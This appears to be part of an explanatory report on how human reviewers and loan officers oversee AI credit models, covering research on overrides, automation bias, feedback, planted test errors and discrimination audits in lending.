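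| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
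| Customer officer works in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

On a loan of 100,000 yuan, a comment about family support is associated with an extra 460 yuan of profit, and a shared home province with a loss of about 1,000 yuan. Officers may be more lenient with people from their home province. Loan officers also rarely visit customer officers in remote regions, so they have less chance to check the quality of the customer officers' work.

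Targets gave officers another reason to lend too freely. The lender rewarded officers for the number of loans they approved and showed everyone's progress in real time on a large screen. An officer who had fallen behind could catch up by approving a doubtful application.

The largest difference is for borrowers with loans elsewhere, and its cause is unclear. The December draft treated these borrowers as complex cases that strained officers' attention. The April draft instead takes the result as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on AI even when it performs better. Both explanations are plausible, but a borrower's other debts do not directly measure the officer's attitude to AI.

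Tiredness had a smaller effect. The December draft also found that officers contributed less in the half hour before the company's free 5pm dinner, a measure the April draft omits. Together, all the circumstances, the month, the industry and the officer explain only about 3% of the variation in contributions. Knowing about the circumstances can help a lender design the job, but is of little use for predicting which override will go wrong.

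### Paying officers for quality

On 1 July 2024, the lender changed how it evaluated officers. Until then, it had not explicitly considered the quality of their loans. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's approvals over the previous 12 months.

Officers seem to have made better use of soft information afterwards. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points. The loss on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

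But the loss associated with falling behind grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points. Approving loans at peak hours, which had made no difference before, now reduced the contribution by 0.60 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that considering quality takes more mental effort, so tiredness does more harm. The number of approvals still counted for half the evaluation, which may be why pressure to keep up remained a problem.

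The policy applied to everyone at once, so there was no control group. Officers had also gained six months of experience with the AI, and fewer loans from the second half of the year had matured in time for the study (7,115, compared with 11,375 from the first half).

An officer who earns £10 for every approval gains by approving everyone. A better-balanced bonus, based on the £8,000 loan, might pay £8 for each loan repaid and deduct £60 for each default, the same ratio as the bank's own gains and losses. The officer would then gain only by approving applicants with a probability of default below 11.8%, the bank's own cut-off. Unlike a target for the default rate alone, this bonus also gives the officer a reason not to refuse good borrowers. The drawbacks are that the bank must wait for loans to mature before it can pay, and that a careful officer may earn less in an unlucky year.

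### How far to trust the findings

Liu, who also studied loan officers at another Chinese lender, has raised two objections to the Zhejiang study. Commenting on its April draft in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) calls the assumption about default risk the most troubling. The researchers assumed that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's. But if an officer doubles a loan and the borrower cannot repay it, the larger loan may have caused the default. In that case, the officer did more damage than the study records.

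The same assumption could also be unfair to the officers. If borrowers drew the whole amount and repaid it in equal monthly instalments, the payment on the average loan would be about 8,700 yuan a month on the AI's terms and 7,600 yuan on the officers' terms. The AI's loan is smaller, but it has a shorter term and a higher interest rate. Some borrowers who managed the officers' payments might have defaulted on the AI's.

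Liu also objects that the study includes only approved loans. An officer who learns that an applicant's family will help may approve the loan and write a comment noting this. If the family refuses to help, the officer may decline the loan, and it never enters the data. Liu expects this to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, and it may also understate the harm from personal ties and targets. He suggests counting the applicants whom the AI would have approved but officers refused. If they are fewer than 5%, there is little to worry about, but at 20% to 30% the findings would need stronger caveats.

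Chen and colleagues also tested several other assumptions, including one that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their credit limit, unless the AI's limit was too low to allow it. Under that assumption, only two of the five signs of soft information still had a statistically significant benefit, and the gains were smaller. All three measures of personal ties and pressure were still associated with statistically significant losses. The study's evidence that poor incentives do harm is therefore stronger than its evidence that soft information helps.

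The slider experiment strengthens the case for soft information because Costello and colleagues assigned discretion at random and found gains where public information was scarcest. Its results on competition also fit the Chinese lender's trouble with targets, since in both cases people took more credit risk when they stood to gain from extra business. Loan officers are likely to help most when they have information the model lacks and no other reason to change its advice.

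A bank therefore should not simply encourage officers to disagree with the model more often. The researcher Tian Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that in another field experiment with loan evaluations, the gains came from a few well-targeted corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Neither of the two main studies took place at an ordinary commercial bank. Trade credit is short-term and usually carries no interest, and the slider experiment followed payments for only two months. The Chinese results come from one lender that faced an interest-rate cap and had recently hired its officers. Loan officers may have less to discover at a bank that already sees its customers' accounts. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial in a more typical setting, planned for September 2025 to September 2026. Randomly chosen loan officers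 can use an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans, and the rest work without it, so the trial can measure what the assistant adds to officers' decisions. Because the AI never decides alone, the trial can't measure how much officers add to its decisions.

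## Why reviewers miss the model's errors, and what helps

Loan officers can improve on a model when they have information it lacks. Banks also expect reviewers to catch the model's mistakes, which is harder when reviewers have only the information the model used and a few minutes per case.

Suppose a reviewer handles 500 recommendations a week, and 1% of them, or five, are wrong. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, they will sign off on three or four wrong recommendations a week, or about 180 a year, and the bank's records will show that a person considered each one.

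The reviewer can also replace correct recommendations with wrong ones. Doing this to 2% of the 495 correct recommendations would add about ten errors a week, while the review removes one or two. If all errors are equally harmful, the review helps only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 0.3% of the correct recommendations.

### Rare errors and short reviews

People who search for something rare tend to search less carefully over time. In the example, a reviewer who agrees with everything is right 99% of the time. Because the reviewer notices only one or two errors a week, the model appears to be wrong in 0.3% of cases instead of 1%. This loss of vigilance is known as automation complacency. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about it.

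A better model may lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or one error a week, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 30% to 10% because errors are so rare. The bank is still better off, since fewer errors get through. But it now pays a full salary to a reviewer who catches one error every ten weeks.

Time pressure has a similar effect on a reviewer who is paying attention. A reviewer with 500 cases in a 37.5-hour week has four and a half minutes for each. Comparing a payslip with bank statements and phoning an employer takes longer than that, so the reviewer has to skip some checks, and the obvious ones to skip are those the model seems to have done already.

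### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may give a machine's recommendation too much weight. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants used nine facts about each of several US high-school students to predict how the student had ranked in a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They received a suggested answer from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers picked the suggestions so that those from the two sources were almost identical. Some participants had to accept the suggestion, and the rest could change it.

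The participants who could change the model's suggestion did so 63% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with final answers off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the suggestion. Those who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

Participants also intervened less when the suggestion was most wrong. They changed 60% of the suggestions with large errors (at least 26 percentiles) and 64% of the others. The changes they made averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. They showed automation bias by making smaller changes to the model's suggestions than to another person's.

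The participants had only the nine facts the model used, and they couldn't tell from those facts which students had done unexpectedly well or badly. A bank's reviewer likewise can't tell which borrowers who look safe on paper will later lose their jobs. But if the model has misread a payslip, the reviewer can find the correct figure in the file. The experiment is therefore better evidence about prediction errors than about data errors. Trained staff might also do better than students, though Sele and Chugunova point out that experts may rely less on good advice.

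Screen layout may also encourage reviewers to agree with the model. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and they either confirm or modify its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that someone will reoffend are correct. Most of the assessments may be low-risk ones that staff are right to confirm, so high agreement alone does not prove automation bias. A bank with a similar figure should check whether its reviewers disagree more often when the model is wrong.

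### The personal cost of disagreeing

Reviewers can blame the model if they follow a bad recommendation, but only themselves if they override a good one. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied what shapes such choices in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

The lenders' systems show customer advisers a traffic-light rating for each application. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means refuse it. Yellow means the system cannot reach a clear result, so the adviser asks a risk analyst to assess the application largely independently of the system. Staff can also override a green or red light, or process an unusual application by hand.

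Züger and colleagues identified 14 influences on the quality of these decisions, half concerning the people and half the technology. One is the lender's error culture. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may study a case longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Another is whether staff understand the system. Some advisers called it AI, although managers explained that it follows fixed rules. Even some experts in the lending process greatly overestimated its abilities. An adviser who thinks the system has learned from millions of loans has less reason to question it than one who knows it applies a simple rule about income.

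One adviser described a man who took severance ten months before his pension began. The money more than covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. A similar problem arose with parents on parental leave, and staff handled their home loan manually. Overrides could also be unfair. Another interviewee complained that colleagues had turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry.

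The study relies on what people in the industry said about their work. It did not measure whether lenders with a more forgiving error culture make better decisions.

Worry about blame may also push reviewers towards caution. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 study of loans priced by AI, found that human review led to significantly higher interest rates, even among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The changes helped predict who would default, so the reviewers had noticed real risks. But the study suggests that they may also have added a safety margin because they were unsure about the AI or worried about their own position. A higher rate makes the reviewer look prudent if the loan goes bad, but it costs the borrower more even if the loan is repaid.

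### Reviewers who ignore a good model

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more context about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, even though both came from the same image. An underwriter who thinks an applicant is risky because of a missed payment makes the same mistake by counting the model's high risk score as separate evidence when it is based on the same payment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a person decide a case alone than to have a person decide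 it with AI assistance.

Experienced staff can be hard to sway with a model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers built two models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to get in.

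This is good evidence against the idea that people always follow a model's score. However, the score was only a guide to which applications deserved early attention, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. A bank reviewer who sees the word "decline" and has four minutes to decide is under much more pressure to agree. The experiment also can't show whether the officers were right to give the score so little attention, because admissions decisions have no single correct answer.

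Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could treat wrong scores differently only if they had some other way to judge the risk.

### Combinations of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

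People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three figures from each of two tasks in an earlier experiment.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
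| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If this applies to lending, human review would not have been worthwhile at the US car lender, where the automated system beat the underwriters.

These experiments are a few years old and used weaker AI than banks can buy today. As models improve, more tasks should fall into the group where the AI does better alone and a reviewer tends to make decisions worse. But later work suggests the experiments also gave people little chance to become good reviewers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers behind the earlier result. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether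 the participant's answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (0.30), although the plausible range for that estimate is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

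Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning, a particular problem in lending. Fraud reviewers can learn more easily because a customer can often confirm within hours that a payment was genuine.

### The trader who dismissed 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup shows that a warning does little good if people can dismiss it without reading it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

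The trader checked the total in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which are limits a trader can override, and the rest came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. Another pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

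Missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small sales spread over the day. Automatic checks suspended most of it, but Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

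The people monitoring trades did not stop the order either. The team normally responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders, even while it was phoning colleagues to find out why the market had dropped. Another team's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team did not email about the problem until 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate system, which showed that the desk's exposure to the market was negative and growing when it should have been positive.

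The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the missing safeguard as a hard block on an order's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk already had. Such a block would have cancelled the whole order. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

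The case is evidence about the limits of warnings. The soft blocks relied on the trader's attention and stopped nothing. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order whether or not anyone was paying attention. All these controls were conventional software with preset limits, and a person made the original mistake, so the case is not evidence of how people respond to AI recommendations or that AI would have handled the order better.

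A lender can also use hard blocks. For example, its system could block any decline based on an income of zero until a person has confirmed the figure. But hard blocks work only for mistakes that someone has foreseen, so the lender still needs another way to find the rest.

### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they can see why a model made its recommendation. In the field experiment, evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, and the size of the improvement differed between the four conditions.

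Lu told ASU News that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though evaluators did not disagree with it much more often. They were better at noticing when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent. If a model recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan but lists a steady income and no missed payments as the main factors, a reviewer can see that something is wrong without being able to estimate the probability of default any better than the model.

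The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Wang and colleagues found that having evaluators who thought differently from the algorithm led, on its own, to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions.

A machine's explanations may be of little use to reviewers who lack facts to check them against. *Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes another field experiment, which Lu and Zhang ran with a microlending platform in China and judged by default rates. Evaluators could not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine's decisions alone.

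For example, an explanation might say that the model marked down a café because its sales fell in March. A reviewer with no other information can only agree or guess, but one who can also see the café's invoices may find that it closed for two weeks to replace its kitchen. Reviewers' lack of other information could also be why explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

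The two lending experiments are the most relevant evidence for banks because they involved loan evaluations in the field. But Lu and Zhang worked on both, so an independent test at an ordinary bank would be valuable. A reviewer with 500 cases a week also doesn't have time to read more information.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A bank can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments that tested this using a simulated version of RisCanvi. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement.

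Judging first takes longer, because the reviewer must assess the whole file instead of checking a recommendation. If a full assessment takes half an hour, even 25 of the 500 weekly cases would fill a third of the reviewer's time. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer and then ignore good advice, as the radiologists did. Judging first therefore seems best suited to a small sample of ordinary cases and to the few where a mistake would be very expensive. The sample also shows how well reviewers judge without the model's help.

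### Planted errors

A bank can measure how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some. Suppose it adds ten files a week, each with a known mistake, such as an income figure that does not match the payslip, and makes sure that no decision on them reaches a customer. If the reviewer catches 39 of the 130 mistakes planted over 13 weeks, they have caught 30%, and their true catch rate is probably between 22% and 38%. The bank can't calculate this rate from ordinary files because it does not know about the errors that everyone missed.

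Planted errors should also help reviewers stay alert, since 15 of the 510 files each week would contain a mistake instead of five of 500. The bank can also tell the reviewer the right answer the same day, which is never possible when it has to wait for loan repayments. Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback make it reasonable to expect some improvement, but this evidence is indirect, and nobody has shown that planted files lead to better lending.

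The bank should include files where it knows the recommendation is right, or reviewers could score well by objecting to everything. It also has to vary the mistakes, because a reviewer who learns to look for mismatched payslips may get better at passing the test without getting better at finding other mistakes.

### Smaller workloads

Giving reviewers fewer cases helps only if the bank chooses the cases well. Suppose the bank cuts the weekly load from 500 cases to 100, which allows more than 22 minutes for each, and the reviewer's catch rate rises from 30% to 80%. If the bank picks the 100 cases at random, they will contain one of the five errors on average, and the reviewer will catch 0.8 errors a week, down from 1.5. If it can pick 100 cases that contain four of the errors, the reviewer will catch 3.2.

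The studies of the US credit union and the Zhejiang lender both suggest that overwork harms lending decisions. There is much less evidence on how many cases a reviewer can handle well, and that number must depend on the type of loan. A bank could find out by planting errors, varying reviewers' workload, and measuring what share of the errors they catch.

### Freedom to disagree

Reviewers also need the authority to reject a recommendation without being penalised for it. Interviews by Züger and colleagues suggest that fear of consequences discourages overrides. The best evidence that more freedom can help comes from the slider experiment with trade-credit suppliers, but the gains there were limited to customers with little public information, so freedom is unlikely to help a reviewer who has no information of their own.

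A bank has to be able to act on a reviewer's repeated bad decisions, so removing every penalty would go too far. It could instead judge overrides on what the reviewer could have known at the time, and examine just as closely a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the model. When a bank requires a written justification only for disagreement, a reviewer who objects has ten minutes more work than one who signs off. To test whether this matters, the bank could drop the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

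## Discrimination by models and by the people who oversee them

The errors that reviewers miss or add may fall more heavily on one group of applicants than another. Suppose three-quarters of the applicants who would have repaid are men, and a bank wrongly refuses 5% of all applicants who would have repaid. The bank could be refusing 4% of the creditworthy men and 8% of the creditworthy women. US lenders leave race and sex out of their models because the law forbids using them, but this does not guarantee equal treatment.

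### How a model can discriminate without data on race or sex

A model can discriminate through a proxy, which is a variable closely associated with a trait the model does not use. Part-time work is more common among women, for example, so a model that deducts points for it will lower women's scores on average. The deduction may be justified if part-time workers default more often. Removing the variable may change little, since occupation and career breaks carry some of the same information.

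Thin data can cause unequal treatment even when two groups are equally risky. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half with a 4% probability of default and half with 24%. People in one group have long credit records, so the model can separate the safer half from the riskier half, and the bank approves the safer 500. The other group consists of recent immigrants with short records. The model cannot distinguish between them and assigns each the average probability, 14%, which is above the 11.8% cut-off for the £8,000 loan. The bank refuses all 1,000 immigrants, including 480 in the safer half who would have repaid.

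In that example the model's average was right for both groups. A model is miscalibrated when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same loan, and the model gives each of them a 12.5% probability of default.

| | Applicants | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults if approved | Actual default rate | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
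| Women | 250 | 31 | 20 | 8% | £256 |
| Men | 750 | 94 | 105 | 14% | −£152 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 125 | 125 | 12.5% | −£50 |

The bank refuses everyone because the predicted default rate of 12.5% is above the cut-off. It is right to refuse the men, but it would have earned £64,000 by lending to the women. Checking the total number of defaults would not reveal the problem, because the model predicted that total exactly.

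### An audit of 79,251 fintech loans

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, looked for this kind of error at a large US online lending platform that approved and priced personal loans with no human involvement. The platform gave the researchers repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the risk variables in its model. Lenders may not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses. It also estimated sex from first names.

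The researchers used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, because riskier borrowers pay higher rates. Comparing default rates would be misleading. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most applicants in one group have a 2% risk while most in another have 8%. The second group would default four times as often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

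Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Relative to their actual risk, women therefore paid too much compared with men, and Black borrowers paid too little compared with other groups.

Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. Lower profits might have come from safer borrowers, because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but its target returns for men and Black borrowers were among the highest. Some groups might also have been better at shopping around for cheap loans, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

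The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same variables. The model slightly overestimated women's risk and significantly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's actual interest rates fit this pattern, since among borrowers paying the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers.

Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the errors. Under the corrected model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, and Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. The correction barely improved the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that it would rate a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that compared models only on this measure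 would have little reason to notice the errors.

Using race and sex to set prices would remove the price gaps, but US law prohibits this as disparate treatment, which means intentionally basing a decision on a protected trait. Many people would also object to charging Black borrowers more because of their race, however accurate the prices were. Courts have recognised a second kind of discrimination, disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The platform avoided disparate treatment by leaving out race and sex, but it may have caused a disparate impact on women.

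The audit covers one lender's prices and cannot detect unfair refusals. Estimating race from names and addresses may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

### Racial gaps in human and automated lending

The platform had no underwriters, so the audit cannot show whether people would have treated these borrowers more evenly. Studies of other US loans offer a partial comparison. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used confidential records of mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The records included applicants' credit scores, their debts and recommendations from automated underwriting systems that do not use race, but the lenders made the final decisions.

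Lenders refused minority applicants more often than white applicants, and the automated systems also recommended approving minority applicants less often. Recorded risks such as credit scores and debts explained most of the difference in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risks missing from the data explained at least some of it. Biased staff therefore seem to have played a smaller part than earlier research suggested. But the comparison assumes that a given credit score indicates the same risk in every group, which is false if the score is miscalibrated.

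*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, a study of the Paycheck Protection Program by Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, found a larger effect from automation. Under this pandemic scheme, private lenders made small firms loans that the US government guaranteed, so lenders had no reason to turn a firm away for fear of default. A 2021 draft compared firms in the same area and industry with loans of similar size. Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender instead of a traditional bank. The difference was larger in places with more racial hostility.

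Banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. Automation may have helped by removing biased staff from the process, but it also made small loans worthwhile and let banks serve a wider area. These lenders also did not have to predict who would default. The study is therefore good evidence that automation can widen access to loans, but it does not show that credit models treat Black applicants fairly.

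### Whether people correct a biased AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested what happens when a person oversees a model known to be biased, which neither of the studies above did. Their experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources (HR).

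The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which then tripled. The applicant could return any amount to the lender, or nothing. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

The researchers used the results to train two AIs for each task. The "generic" AI used sex and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used neither trait. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw grades from the generic AI, and a third saw grades from the fair AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if they chose applicants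 who performed well.

| | Lending: units sent back by chosen applicants | Hiring: sums completed by chosen applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Always following the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

In the lending task, bankers who decided alone did no better than chance. They did not discriminate by sex, nationality or age, so the preference for women in the combined results presumably came mainly from the HR staff. The bankers also put more weight on income than the HR staff did. In the hiring task, professionals who decided alone gave income no weight. Bankers said they relied on the AI less than HR staff did, and considered it less fair and less accurate.

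Gaudeul and colleagues report the AIs' effect on discrimination only for the two professions combined. Even when the AI graded one applicant much better than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and, despite the warning, rated it just as fair. Their behavior was therefore more a case of ignoring both AIs most of the time than of automation bias.

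The AIs still had some influence. Professionals who decided alone chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, and this bias disappeared with the fair AI. The conference paper reports that the generic AI created a bias against women, but *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, found that it reduced the overall bias in favour of women and created a bias against them only among male professionals.

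The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, and Germans who used it still favoured Germans. The preferences that professionals stated before the experiment influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. A bank that tests only its model could therefore conclude that its lending is fair when its staff's final decisions are not.

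The lending task was not much like bank lending. All the applicants could afford to repay and chose whether to, while real borrowers often default because they run out of money. Banks also do not usually have to choose between two applicants. The researchers trained the AIs on the same 528 people whom the professionals judged, so the AIs would probably do less well with new applicants. The experiment is better evidence that people may fail to correct a biased AI than of how large the effect would be in a bank.

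In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An underwriter could then learn, for example, that they refuse women twice as often as men with the same score.

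### Referring uncertain cases to people

Referring cases to human reviewers can disadvantage a group even if no reviewer is prejudiced. Sargeant and colleagues argue that groups with a history of exclusion from credit often have incomplete records, so the model's predictions about them are more uncertain. If a bank withholds uncertain predictions and has loan officers decide those cases, members of these groups wait longer, and their results depend more on which officer they get.

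Suppose a bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants, all with a 4% risk of default. The model is too uncertain about 50 people in one group and 300 in the other, so the bank refers them to the skilled underwriter from the earlier example, who approves 85% of good borrowers. The underwriter will wrongly refuse about seven people in the first group and 43 in the second, although both groups are equally creditworthy and the model would have approved all of these people.

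Under the UK's Equality Act, this could be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The bank could defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrong decisions, but it would need evidence that its reviewers prevent them and that a less harmful method would not work. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show the reviewer every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. This keeps all applicants in the same process, but a reviewer may treat the warning as a reason to refuse the application.

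Another option they suggest is to set different uncertainty thresholds for different groups. If a bank set them by race or sex, it would face much the same conflict as the US platform, because UK law allows almost no justification defence for direct discrimination.

The case against referral depends on how well people use their discretion. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favour groups already better off, but the study they cite, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, is about judges' bail decisions. In trade credit, lenders with more discretion had fewer late payments from firms with little public information, so people can sometimes compensate for limited data.

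*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, argues for human judgement. If a mother's income falls during parental leave, an adviser who knows she will soon return to her old salary can prevent a discriminatory refusal. A bank can check whether referring applications to a person helps or harms a group by comparing refusals and waiting times between groups.

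### Earnest's model and its underwriters

A Massachusetts settlement shows how human and automated discrimination can be connected. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit breaking the law, and no court ruled on them.

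The attorney general alleged that a model for refinancing student loans discriminated through a proxy. Until September 2017, the model's score depended partly on the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different scores because of where they had studied. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in approvals and in loan terms. The Justice Department has sued another lender, SouthEast, for racial discrimination over its use of the same rate to decide which colleges' graduates could apply.

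Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the US. It applied this rule before assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

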